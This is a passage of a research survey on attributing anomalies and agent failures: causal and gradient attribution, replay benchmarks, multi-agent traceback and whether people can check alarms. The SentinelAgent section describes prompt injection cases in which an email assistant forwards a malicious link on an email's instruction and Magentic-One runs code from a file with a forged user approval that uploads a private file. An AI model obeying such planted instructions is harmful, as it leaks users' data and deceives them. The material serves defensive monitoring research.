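Knowing what causes what can settle the order. Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, assume that the causal links are known and score each value by how unexpected it is given its direct causes. The motor heats the casing, so the table's first row applies and the faulty sensor gets the whole score. Janzing and colleagues then use Shapley values to divide the score of one chosen variable among the variables that influence it. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) takes a related approach that holds a variable responsible only for the part of its value that its causes don't determine, so a variable that merely passes on a deviation isn't blamed.

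Without a causal model, an engineer can replace one sensor's reading with a healthy one and see how far the score falls. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, define a sensor's attribution as the average fall,

$$\phi_j=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)-f(x_{-j},x'_j)\big],$$

where $f$ is the anomaly score, $x_{-j}$ is the other sensors' readings and $x'_j$ is the replacement. They argue against drawing the replacement at random from all healthy readings, because this can create combinations that never occur. Suppose the motor and casing sensors both correctly read 3 after heavy work. A random replacement for the motor reading would raise the score from 5 to 13.9 on average, just because a cool motor in a hot casing is odd. They draw the replacement from healthy moments when the other sensors had similar readings, which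 would leave the average score in this example at 5.

But if the other sensors are faulty, the replacement will be wrong too. In the original example, the casing sensor's false reading of 5 implies a motor reading of about 4, so the healthy motor sensor gets an attribution of 21.7. A random replacement gives it −1.4, which is closer to the truth. Mishra and colleagues report that their method identified faulty sensors more accurately than earlier methods on two benchmarks, including a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors. The method is therefore worth trying, but an engineer should still check any sensor it identifies as faulty against evidence from outside the correlated group.

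### Gradients and the choice of a normal point

A gradient measures how quickly the score changes when one input changes slightly. At the anomaly itself, the gradient may be small or noisy, so Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from a normal point $x'$ to the anomaly $x$ and adds up each input's effect along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_d(x,x')=(x_d-x'_d)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

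The attributions add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, the difference in score between the two points. The score must be differentiable, which rules out, for example, a count of repeated tool calls.

The result depends on which normal point the line starts from. If it starts where both temperature sensors read 0, the healthy motor sensor gets 0, because its reading doesn't change along the line. If it starts from readings of 1.5 and 2, which are also ordinary, the motor sensor gets 8.5 and the casing sensor 24.2.

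Sipple and Youssef (2022), in *A general-purpose method for applying Explainable AI for Anomaly Detection*, recommend using the nearest normal point as the starting point because it gives the simplest explanation. In the temperature example, this is the second starting point, so the method attributes the anomaly to the healthy sensor. In their own illustration, an anomaly is equally far from two groups of normal points, and switching from one group to the other shifts the entire attribution from one variable to the other. They consider both attributions valid because each correctly describes how the anomaly differs from a particular normal state. An alarm that uses this method should therefore show the normal point as well as the attribution.

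Sipple and Youssef also proposed a way to measure attributions against expert judgement. Technicians marked the $n$ variables that mattered for diagnosing a fault, and each marked variable received a target $\beta_d=1/n$, while the others received 0. If $B_d$ is a method's attribution to variable $d$, its attribution error over $D$ variables is

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\left|B_d-\beta_d\right|.$$

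The tests covered Integrated Gradients, SHAP (which approximates Shapley values) and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the anomaly). One dataset had 448 anomalous observations of 16 variables from an aircraft engine whose fuel pump had partly failed. The other had 406 anomalous observations of 12 variables from a ventilation unit with a faulty temperature sensor. The table also includes the error, calculated from the formula, of a method that assigns zero to every variable.

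| Method | Aircraft | Ventilation unit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 6.0% | 7.5% |
| SHAP | 7.4% | 13.1% |
| LIME | 12.8% | 13.8% |
| Naming nothing | 6.25% | 8.3% |

Integrated Gradients did significantly better than the other two methods but only slightly better than naming nothing. SHAP and LIME did worse than naming nothing on both datasets. The error is an average over all variables, so even a useless attribution can have an error that looks small. The definition requires attributions to be non-negative and sum to at most 1, which limits the error to 12.5% for 16 variables. LIME's error was 12.8%, so its outputs were apparently on a different scale. The 854 observations came from only two faults.

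In *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) take a model's prediction that is far from what happened and calculate how much each input would need to be corrected to make the outcome likely. This avoids choosing a normal point. They tested the method on predictions of a building's energy use and relied on expert feedback to judge the results.

### The refund agent after two timeouts

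The order of events in a run is known, so the surprise of each step given the history already resembles Janzing and colleagues' score. The attribution still depends on how much of that history the baseline uses.

Suppose the refund agent's first two refund calls timed out and the third succeeded. Timeouts have a probability of 0.002 here, lower than in the earlier example, so each carries 8.97 bits of surprise. Healthy agents retry after a timeout with probability 0.60, so each retry carries 0.74 bits. The table divides this run's surprise under three baselines.

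| Baseline | Two repeated refunds | Two timeouts | Other events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only, given the previous tool | 13.3 bits | Not scored | 0.9 bits |
| Actions given the previous tool, plus responses | 13.3 bits | 17.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Actions given the previous tool and its result, plus responses | 1.5 bits | 17.9 bits | 0.9 bits |

Every row describes the same run. Under the first baseline, the agent's repeated refunds account for 94% of the surprise. Under the third, they account for only 7%, and the refund tool accounts for 88%. An operator who got the first alarm would probably investigate the agent, while one who got the third would call the payment provider.

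The third baseline is the best predictor, and it correctly indicates that the timeouts were the unusual part of the run. But a timeout means only that no confirmation arrived in time, so the payments may still have gone through and the customer may have been paid three times. Before retrying, the agent should have checked whether the order had already been refunded. Its retries have low surprise under this baseline because healthy agents usually retry too, and most of those agents may have avoided a duplicate refund only because the first payment had failed.

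An expected action can therefore be unacceptable, and a better baseline can make an alarm less likely to point to it. A rule that forbids a second refund until the agent has checked the first would still flag the retry, however common retries are. The operator needs both alarms, one to get the payment service repaired and one to change what the agent does when that service fails.

Conversely, the agent is sometimes blamed for a fault in its tools. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examined 102 failures of tool-using agents, 56 of which human labels attributed to the path between the model and the tool, where software can alter a call or its result. A language-model judge that read each whole transcript blamed the model for 97 of the 102. Another judge, which went step by step, correctly blamed the path in 29 of the 56 cases, but also wrongly blamed it in 20 of the other 46. The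 paper's own check, which makes no language-model calls, agreed with the labels much better (a kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The transcript doesn't show what the tool received, so no way of dividing the transcript's surprise could have identified an altered call. To detect one, the operator has to log the call at both ends.

### Tracing an alarm to one agent in a team

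When several agents work together, the first to behave oddly may be reacting to another agent's mistake. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, try to find the agent where the trouble began. Their method starts from the surprise of each agent's currently preferred action,

$$J_i(o_i)=-\log\pi_i(a_i^*\mid o_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes and $a_i^*$ is the action it prefers. The method changes the observation by a small amount $\eta$ and measures how far the result departs from a straight-line prediction:

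$$R_i=J_i(o_i+\eta)-J_i(o_i)-\nabla J_i(o_i)^\top\eta.$$

A large departure means the agent's choice is unstable. The method flags an agent when $R_i$ goes well outside the range seen in fault-free runs, and treats the first agent flagged as the suspect.

The traceback then looks for a teammate that may have disturbed the suspect. It uses a critic, a network that estimates an agent's future reward from the whole team's actions. The critic's gradient shows how strongly a teammate's action affects the suspect, and its curvature shows whether a small deviation would be amplified or damped. For each teammate, the traceback adds up unusual values of $R$ over the preceding steps, counting only steps with amplification and giving recent ones more weight. It moves to the teammate with the largest total and repeats the search from there, until it finds no significant influence or returns to an agent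 it has already visited.

In one run with five agents, the researchers attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. The method flagged agent 1 first, at step 7, but the traceback correctly pointed to agent 3.

They tested the method in Simple Spread, where agents must spread out to cover landmarks, and in a StarCraft II battle between two teams of three. They ran 500 base episodes for each Simple Spread team size and 100 for StarCraft, with agents trained by two algorithms, MADDPG and HATRPO. To create a failure, they forced one agent to take its worst action, and they treated that agent as the true source of the failure.

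| Task | Training algorithm | First agent flagged was correct | Correct after traceback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 92.8% |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 99.2% |
| StarCraft II | MADDPG | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| StarCraft II | HATRPO | 94.8% | 98.3% |

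In most of the cases the method gets right, the source is the first agent flagged. When that agent was a downstream victim, the traceback found the true source in 40% to 71% of cases, according to the results table, although the text gives a rate as high as 76.9% for StarCraft. Shefin and colleagues did not compare the method with alternatives, because they knew of none that addressed the same problem.

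They also tested the influence measure by intervening. For each pair of agents, they made the same attack at a moment when the critic predicted strong amplification and at another when it didn't. Attacking at the predicted moment caused longer instability in 71% to 82% of the comparisons in Simple Spread, but in only 55% to 60% in StarCraft, compared with 50% expected by chance. The traceback's explanation of how trouble spread in StarCraft is therefore less certain than its accuracy in naming the attacked agent suggests.

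The method assumes that each failure starts with a single agent, which was true in these tests by design. It also needs access to the agents' policies and to a differentiable critic, which an operator who rents a language model from a provider doesn't have.

### SentinelAgent's entry points and paths

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring teams of language-model agents through their recorded messages and tool calls. The monitor represents a run as a graph, with agents and tools as nodes and the messages and calls between them as edges. Before deployment, a language model reads the system's design and suggests possible attack paths, and security experts revise the list.

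During a run, other models check individual nodes and edges for problems such as hidden instructions. If the run also follows a listed attack path, SentinelAgent repeats the checks along that path at a more sensitive setting. The alert gives the attack's entry point, its path and the weakness at each node. If the checks find nothing wrong on a suspicious path, a person decides whether it is an attack.

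One of the two case studies is an email assistant. In one attack, the assistant followed an instruction in an email to forward a message with a malicious link to another address. He and colleagues say that SentinelAgent detected an incorrect transition from the agent that classifies emails to the agent that replies to them. But their description of normal operation includes this transition, because the assistant answers routine emails automatically. The useful evidence must therefore have come from the email's content and the recipient's address. The replying agent's instructions included forwarding emails "if necessary", so this is another expected action with an unacceptable result.

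The other case study is Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose team of agents. He and colleagues describe an attack hidden in a user's request, which SentinelAgent traced from an ambiguous prompt through the coordinating agent to the execution of malicious code. But in a transcript they print for this case, the user only asks the team to open a file and process its contents. The file contains the malicious instructions and appears to include a forged conversation in which the user approves running the code. The code then uploads a private file to an outside server. An alert that named the user's prompt as the entry point would lead an investigator to examine the prompt instead of the file that contained the instructions.

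He and colleagues created the attacks themselves, so they knew where each one began. They report that SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both case studies, but give no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measure of how often it identified the entry point or path correctly.

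## Which step caused the failure

An attribution can show which steps of a run were unusual, but finding the step that caused the failure means working out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently at that step.

### The decisive step

The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a success. Let $Y(t,a')$ be 1 if the run succeeds when the agent takes action $a'$ at step $t$ and then continues on its own, and 0 if it fails. The decisive step is

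$$t^*=\min\{t:\;Y(t,a')=1\text{ for the correct action }a'\}.$$

If the refund agent looks up the order, reads the policy, refunds $90 instead of $40 and sends the email, the refund is the decisive step. Agents choose actions partly at random, so $Y$ varies between attempts and the comparison is between probabilities of success.

The definition is less clear when a run contains two errors and either would be enough to fail it. Suppose the agent refunds the wrong amount and then emails the wrong customer. If the other steps stay as they were, correcting one error leaves the other, so the run still fails and no step is decisive, although both errors are obvious. But if the agent continues on its own after the refund is corrected, it may email the right customer this time, which would make the refund decisive.

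An agent can also repair an early error. Suppose it mistypes the order number, then looks up the right order, reads the policy and refunds $90 instead of $40. Fixing the typo would not have prevented the overpayment, so the typo is not decisive. But in a rerun from the corrected lookup, the agent chooses the amount again and may happen to get it right, so a single rerun could make the typo look like the cause.

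The hardest case is an omission, such as when the refund agent sends its email without paying the refund. Replacing the email with a refund would fix the run, so the email counts as the cause under the definition, even though it did no damage and the agent could still have paid the refund afterwards.

Naagarajan and Streif use a stricter definition, under which a step is decisive only if it makes the goal unreachable. They could test this directly in τ-bench because success there depends on the final state of a database. They applied the task's correct actions to a fresh database to get the target state. After each step of a failed run, they checked whether the remaining correct actions could still produce that state. The decisive step is the first one after which those actions can no longer produce it.

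Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) had a step after which success was out of reach. The share was 36% on the airline tasks and 2% on the shop tasks, and in a separate test on τ²-bench's telecoms tasks it was 87%. The share also depends on how "out of reach" is defined. For a coding agent, the check was to apply the known correct repair after each step. Under the strict criterion, which required the repaired program to pass its tests, 8% of failures became unrecoverable at some point. When the criterion was only whether the repair could still be applied to the code, the figure was 52%.

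### The rule that always names the last step

Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, made identifying the step that caused a failure a standard test for language models. It contains 184 failed runs, 126 by algorithm-generated teams of agents and 58 by hand-crafted teams, each labeled with the step that caused the failure. According to Naagarajan and Streif, the original methods identified the right step in 25.5% of the first group and 8.8% of the second. The best published results have since risen to 51.6% and 29.3%.

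Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step, without reading the run. On three sets of their own τ-bench runs, the rule was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. Most of these failures were omissions, and the labelling convention assigns an omission to the step where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. Many runs were also very short. In one set, 14 of the 34 failed runs had only one step, so the last step was the only possible answer.

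The advantage disappeared on 38 failures for which replay confirmed a decisive step. The best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 43% for random guessing. The 67% to 96% range therefore reflects the labels. It also does not carry over to Who&When, where always naming the first step is right for 16% of the algorithm-generated runs and always naming the last is right for 12% of the hand-crafted ones.

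A labeling convention like this can also make a competent judge score poorly. One language-model judge, Mistral-Small-24B, tended to name an early cause and matched 41% of the labels on one set of airline runs. It matched 85% when Naagarajan and Streif told it that omissions are labeled at the point where the agent gives up.

Their correction is to report a method's gain over the best rule that ignores content,

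$$L=\text{accuracy of the method}-\text{accuracy of the best positional rule}.$$

The positional rules always name the first, middle or last step. To avoid favouring whichever rule happens to fit the data, the paper chooses the best rule on a random half of the runs, scores it on the other half, and averages over many such splits. It also applies the correction to published Who&When results, including those of four later methods: RAFFLES, CHIEF, CORRECT and AgenTracer-8B (a language model trained for the task). For these results, it recomputes the best rule on each random resample of the runs. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

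| Method | Algorithm-generated runs | Hand-crafted runs |
|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | 35.7 | 15.5 |
| CHIEF | Not listed | 17.2 |
| AgenTracer-8B | 21.4 (27.0 if told the task's answer) | 8.6 (uncertain) |
| CORRECT | 22.2 | 5.1 (uncertain) |
| Best original method | 9.5 (uncertain) | −3.4 (uncertain) |

"Uncertain" means the 95% interval includes zero. RAFFLES keeps an advantage on both groups of runs, CHIEF on the hand-crafted runs, and AgenTracer-8B and CORRECT on the algorithm-generated ones. A larger set of rules further raises the score to beat. Always naming the second step is right for 26.0% of the algorithm-generated runs, slightly more than the best original method but far below the later methods.

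These gains show that the later methods use the content of the runs. The labels may still not identify causes, because human annotators chose them by judgement. In TRAIL, another collection of agent runs, annotators marked more than one error in 81% of the runs, so giving each of those runs a single label would have meant choosing one error from several.

### Replaying a run

A more direct test is to change a step and see what happens. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a procedure for this.

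1. Record the run, including everything the agent could see before each step.
2. Choose a step, keep all earlier steps as they were, and let the same model choose that step's action again under the same conditions.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Subtract the share of these reruns that fail from 100%, since the original run failed. The difference is the step's effect.
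5. Do the same for every other step.

Suppose the refund agent looks up an order, plans to refund $90 instead of $40, issues the refund and sends the email. It plans the wrong amount 30% of the time and always carries out its plan.

| Step chosen again | Reruns that fail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Plan the refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Issue the refund | 100% | 0 points |
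| Send the email | 100% | 0 points |

The lookup was harmless, but redoing it has the same effect as redoing the plan because the agent then plans again. Shah therefore names the plan, the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Redoing the payment step has no effect because the agent had already chosen the amount.

A weakness of this rule is that the step it points to can depend on the number of reruns. Suppose the agent rechecks the amount before paying and catches 10% of its mistakes. Redoing the refund step then has an effect of 10 percentage points. Ten reruns would probably be too few to detect this effect, so the rule would point to the plan. Several hundred reruns would make the effect clear, and the rule would point to the refund.

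Testing one step at a time also gives misleading results when errors cause a failure only together. Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when the agent retries it. Redoing either step alone cuts the failure rate from 100% to 30%, a drop of 70 percentage points. These two drops add up to 140 points, but redoing both steps cuts the rate only to 9%, a drop of 91 points. After one step is redone, redoing the other cuts the rate by only 21 points, from 30% to 9%.

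Shah handles this with Shapley values, which here average 70 and 21 to give each step 45.5 points, for a total of 91. In a simulation with this structure, the method estimated 44 and 45 points for the two steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Shah tested it only on two simulated systems with known answers, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

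Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to grade models that diagnose failures. A model reads a failed run, picks one step and proposes a single replacement action. The benchmark restores the simulated environment to the moment before that step, executes the replacement and lets the original agent continue five times. It also replays the agent's original action five times from the same point, as a placebo. The score is the difference in success rates:

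$$\hat\rho=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a')-\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}Y_j(t,a_t).$$

The placebo matters because agents often recover by luck. When the researchers replayed the original action at a random step, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without the placebo, a useless diagnosis would have received credit for these successes.

In one 44-step run, an agent in an online shop's back office sent a customer a faulty email about compensation for late deliveries. Most of the diagnosing models rewrote the email at step 43. With one of these corrections, all five reruns succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, so the correction scored +80 points. Another model changed a refund at step 42. None of the reruns with that change succeeded, but three of the five placebo reruns did, probably because the agent then rewrote the email on its own. That diagnosis scored −60 points.

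The full test used 62 failures that agents had repeated on fresh attempts. Thirteen models diagnosed them and scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All the models were unsuccessful on the same five failures, perhaps because one action could not undo several separate mistakes.

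Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step lowered its score from 45.2 to 28.1. Canale and Soulis conclude that this last-step shortcut does not transfer to their benchmark, though it works in some cases. The model could still choose which action to take at that step, and when an agent has stopped too early, replacing the ending with the missing action is a good way to repair the omission. When models chose the last step without being forced to, the agent succeeded in 90% of the reruns.

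A repair can fix a failed run without addressing the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy or correcting the refund could fix the run. An operator who wants to rescue the run can use either repair, but a developer who wants to prevent the next failure needs to know that the agent skipped the policy.

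A model can also agree often with other models about which step caused a failure but be worse than some of them at repairing it. GPT-6 Astra picked the other models' most common choice of step for 87% of the failures, the highest rate of any model, but ranked eighth at repairing them.

The more relevant test for a runtime monitor is whether a model can intervene before it is clear that the run will fail. Canale and Soulis had four of the models monitor the same 62 runs live, with one chance to replace an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol's score fell from 45.2 to 30.6, while the other three showed no significant change. GPT-6.1 Sol often intervened too early by making the agent read something, and the agent could still make the same mistake later. All of these results come from one simulated workplace, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

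### What replay requires

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that researchers cannot tell by reading a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it. They say that to claim an agent failed because of something in its history, a researcher should restore the agent's situation, change only that part of the history, and run the agent again. For example, the researcher could repair an earlier error or replace it with harmless text of the same length. They accept a less demanding method if researchers have validated it against such experiments.

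Few studies meet this standard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders classify 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a working intermediate state and continued the same agent, and the other found three. Some methods define the decisive step by what would have happened if that step had been different, but then ask a model to guess the step from the transcript. Others, including Causal Agent Replay, test this by rerunning the agent, but none of those that Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined reports how often a restored run matches the original.

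They show why this matters with 24 saved states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of the agent. They restored each state five times. The five copies always behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the position of the random number generator. When the researchers saved and restored that too, every copy matched the original.

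Whether such a mismatch is harmful depends on the question. Fresh random tool failures are fine for estimating how often a correction works, provided they follow the same distribution. Finding out whether this particular run would have succeeded requires the same tools to fail at the same moments. Sharing a random seed across copies is also a problem, because five reruns then sample the tools' failures only once. In this experiment, the final grade was the same in every condition, so a researcher who checked only the outcomes would have missed the mismatch. Nobody has measured how much such a mismatch changes the behaviour of a real agent.

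Hosted language models add randomness that an operator cannot control. Shah notes that their output can vary even at the setting meant to make it repeatable, because of how servers group and process requests. A local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed produced exactly the same output on replay.

Irreversible actions are a harder limit on replay. A replay of the refund agent must not pay real customers again, so the operator needs test copies of the payment and email tools that respond as the real ones would. Shah excludes tools with lasting side effects, and ReplayRCA runs entirely in simulation.

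Redoing every step also requires many reruns. The failed runs in ReplayRCA average 66 steps, so redoing each step five times would take 330 reruns, or about 11,000 agent steps if each rerun covers half the run on average. Testing a single diagnosis takes ten reruns, including the placebo.

### Learning from successful runs

A method that needs no replay would take much less computation. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, OAT, which learns only from successful runs. OAT starts from a language model's internal activations, like the activation detector described earlier, but it also models how they change from step to step.

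OAT averages the activations within each step and compresses them to 64 numbers, $h_t$. It treats the steps as points along a smooth path and learns a differential equation that reconstructs the paths of successful runs. In a failed run, a step's score is its distance from the reconstructed path,

$$e_t=\lVert h_t-\hat h_t\rVert^2.$$

The method then names either the three highest-scoring steps or every step whose score exceeds the 80th percentile of scores in held-out successful runs.

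Yeh and colleagues count a step if it contains an error that the agent never corrects and that contributes to the failure, even if correcting the step would not have saved the run. When either of two errors would have been enough to cause the failure, this definition can include both. But annotators again have to judge whether an error contributed.

OAT was trained on about 80% of 103 successful runs of tool-using agents on a benchmark called MCP-Atlas, then tested on 88 failed runs from the same benchmark. It was also tested on Who&When, whose tasks and agents were not in its training data. The table shows how often each method named at least one labelled step, and its F1 score on MCP-Atlas.

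| Method | MCP-Atlas | F1 on MCP-Atlas | Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAT, top three steps | 77.7% | 0.420 | 45.1% |
| OAT, threshold | 56.6% | 0.435 | 33.0% |
| Isolation forest | 78.4% | 0.411 | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 25.0% | 0.181 | 27.5% |
| One random step | 28.4% | 0.255 | 13.7% |

OAT did much better than GPT-5, but on MCP-Atlas so did the isolation forest, which scores each step separately. The differential equation therefore added little there. GPT-5 had a lower F1 score than random guessing, which may mean that it applied different criteria for errors than the annotators did.

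The comparison on Who&When also gives OAT three guesses and the random baseline only one. Three different random guesses would find the labelled step about three times as often as one, which is 41% of the time at the rate Yeh and colleagues measured, or 29% going by the run lengths that Naagarajan and Streif report. OAT's 45.1% is better than either, but by much less than the table suggests. OAT did rank steps better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.758 on Who&When and 0.629 on MCP-Atlas. Yeh and colleagues compared it with always naming the first step, but not with always naming the last, so part of this could still come from the steps' position in the run.

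OAT's main advantage is speed. It takes about a second per run, or a few milliseconds if the operator has already saved the activations, while GPT-5 takes about 40 seconds.

### Repairing failed runs with AgentTether

*AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from successful runs, but aims to make the agent's next attempt succeed. The system breaks a failed run into units, each with one decision and its result, and links units that share information. One detector, trained on 21,143 successful runs from other kinds of task, flags units that don't fit their surroundings. Another flags units that are unusual within the run. A language model turns the flagged units into a diagnosis and instructions for the next attempt. The system also records which problems earlier attempts fixed, and can interrupt the agent if the agent starts to ignore the instructions.

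This was tested on τ-bench with an agent built on Qwen3.7-max, which had failed 123 of 261 tasks. Each approach got up to three more attempts per task.

| Approach | Failed tasks repaired, of 123 |
|---|---|
| Retry without feedback | 53 |
| Retry with the evaluator's verdict | 48 |
| Retry after the agent criticises its own run | 55 |
| AgentTether, instructions only | 74 |
| AgentTether, full system | 85 |
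| Full system without the detector trained on successful runs | 57 |
| Full system without memory of earlier attempts | 64 |

The gain over plain retries was largest on the banking tasks, where the full system repaired 49 of 83 failures and plain retries repaired 22. Interruptions helped because agents tend to stop following instructions as a run goes on. When Zhao and colleagues gave instructions only at the start, 71% of the reruns were still following them at the fifth tool call, but fewer than half were doing so from the thirteenth call onward.

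These repairs don't confirm that the system found the decisive step. Each retry starts the task over, so useful advice can help even if it concerns the wrong step. A retry with equally detailed advice about a randomly chosen step would be a fairer control than a retry with no advice.

### Is the most surprising step the cause?

The most surprising step in a run can be different from the one that caused the failure, as happened when the refund agent mistyped an order number. Its second lookup has the highest surprise in the run, 3.3 bits, but that lookup corrected the typo. The $90 refund that caused the failure has a surprise of only 0.5 bits, because the transition table records which tool the agent used but not the amount.

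Naagarajan and Streif also tried picking the step with the most unusual activations as the cause of the failure. This method was right 31%, 53% and 12% of the time on the three sets of runs where the last-step rule scored 67%, 88% and 96%. These results are weak evidence about causes, since most of the labels mark the step where an agent gave up.

Zhao and colleagues' comparison is more informative because it doesn't use that convention. In 78 failed banking runs, they located the first violation, meaning the first required action that the agent got wrong or left out. The unit with the highest anomaly score was a median of 5.5 units away from the violation, compared with 6.0 for a unit chosen only by how late it came. Together, the flagged regions contained the first violation in 72% of the runs, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how much of each run the regions covered.

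One reason for the gap is that one error can lead to others. In these runs, an average of 3.2 more violations followed the first, and a monitor may score the consequences as more unusual than the original mistake. The first violation is also only a proxy for the cause, since an agent may have gone wrong earlier without breaking a requirement.

Surprise is therefore more useful for choosing which steps to replay than for identifying the cause. Replaying three suspected steps five times each takes 15 reruns, compared with 330 for replaying every step of a 66-step run five times. But OAT's three top-scoring steps did not include the labelled step in 55% of the Who&When runs, so if replaying those three doesn't change the outcome, the search has to continue through the rest of the run.

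## Whether people can check an alarm

Replay takes many reruns and a safe copy of the agent's tools, so a person who receives an alarm will often have only the log and a few minutes. An alarm is checkable if the person can tell under those conditions whether the reported event happened and whether it was a problem. If a monitor reports that the refund agent refunded one order twice, the person can confirm the two calls from the log in seconds. But the customer was overpaid only if both payments went through, which the log may not show.

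### Checkable, understandable, persuasive and trusted

An experimenter can measure how well people can check alarms by giving them a mix of true and false ones, with the logs and a time limit, and comparing how often they accept each kind. If they accept 90% of the true alarms and 20% of the false ones, their verdicts are a good guide to which alarms are true, but if they accept 90% of both, their verdicts are no guide at all, however confident they feel.

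An alarm is understandable if a person can restate what it claims. "The agent was careless with the customer's money" is easy to understand, but it identifies no event that anyone could look up. An alarm is persuasive if people tend to accept it whether or not it is true, and trusted if people act on it without checking. Acting without checking may be reasonable if the monitor has a good record, but people will then miss its mistakes.

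A fluent explanation can make a finding convincing without providing the evidence needed to defend it later. University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes 32 interviews that Raghvendra Singh, a doctoral researcher, conducted with security professionals. He studied how they decide whether a finding is convincing enough to act on and defensible enough to justify later. AI tools reduced the number of alerts but gave the professionals more explanations, confidence scores and evidence trails to interpret.

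### What an alarm has to contain

To be checkable, an alarm needs four parts. The table shows them for a repeated refund.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| The step | Step 4, the second refund on the same order |
| The baseline | In past healthy runs, a refund followed a refund 1% of the time |
| The evidence | Both refund calls and their results, with links to the log |
| A test that could refute the alarm | The payment provider's records show only one payment |

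If the alarm doesn't name the step, the person has to search the whole run. Seeing the baseline lets them notice if it is out of date, or if it came from single refunds while this request covers a whole batch. The refuting test lets them find out whether the alarm is wrong. If every possible finding would fit the alarm, checking the log can't show that it is wrong.

An alarm should come with just enough evidence for a person to judge it. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) points out that an analyst given too much information can fail to recognise a true anomaly. It proposes revealing an anomaly's features one at a time until the analyst can decide, so that the number of features revealed measures the effort needed. The evaluation used a simulated analyst, so it doesn't show how much people would benefit.

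*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list to grade models that monitor coding agents. For each of 100 real sessions, the answer key gives the agent's decision, its effect, the choice that the user should confirm, and the smallest set of log entries that supports the finding. In one example, an agent's cleanup routine risks deleting saved data that the user wants to keep. No record could refute an alarm about this decision, because whether to keep the data is up to the user. Such an alarm should state the user's choice instead of a test that could refute the alarm.

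Their method divides the log into entries with fixed identifiers and source locations, then groups related entries without using a language model. A language model then looks for important decisions. In tests with eight monitoring models, the method improved how well the models identified decisions and located evidence in most settings. The tests did not measure whether people can use that evidence to reject a false alarm.

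### Finding errors by reading traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. Participants had no monitor to raise alarms and looked for errors by reading the agent's trace, which lists its steps with summaries and screenshots.

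In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once with the existing interface. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

In another task, the agent's log recorded three items added to a shopping cart, but the browser showed that the agent had added only two. The participant believed the log. A refuting test therefore works best when it uses a source the agent did not write, such as the cart itself.

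The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text that linked its statements to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The list took the longest to review, at about 525 seconds per answer compared with 390 for each of the others. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so these differences may partly reflect how hard the tasks were.

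Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. This is over-reliance, because an agent can choose sensible steps and still carry them out incorrectly. The presence of evidence could also lead people to accept a wrong answer, as one participant did because the display showed the kind of information they would have used to decide.

For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table follow from the reported averages.

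| Result | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

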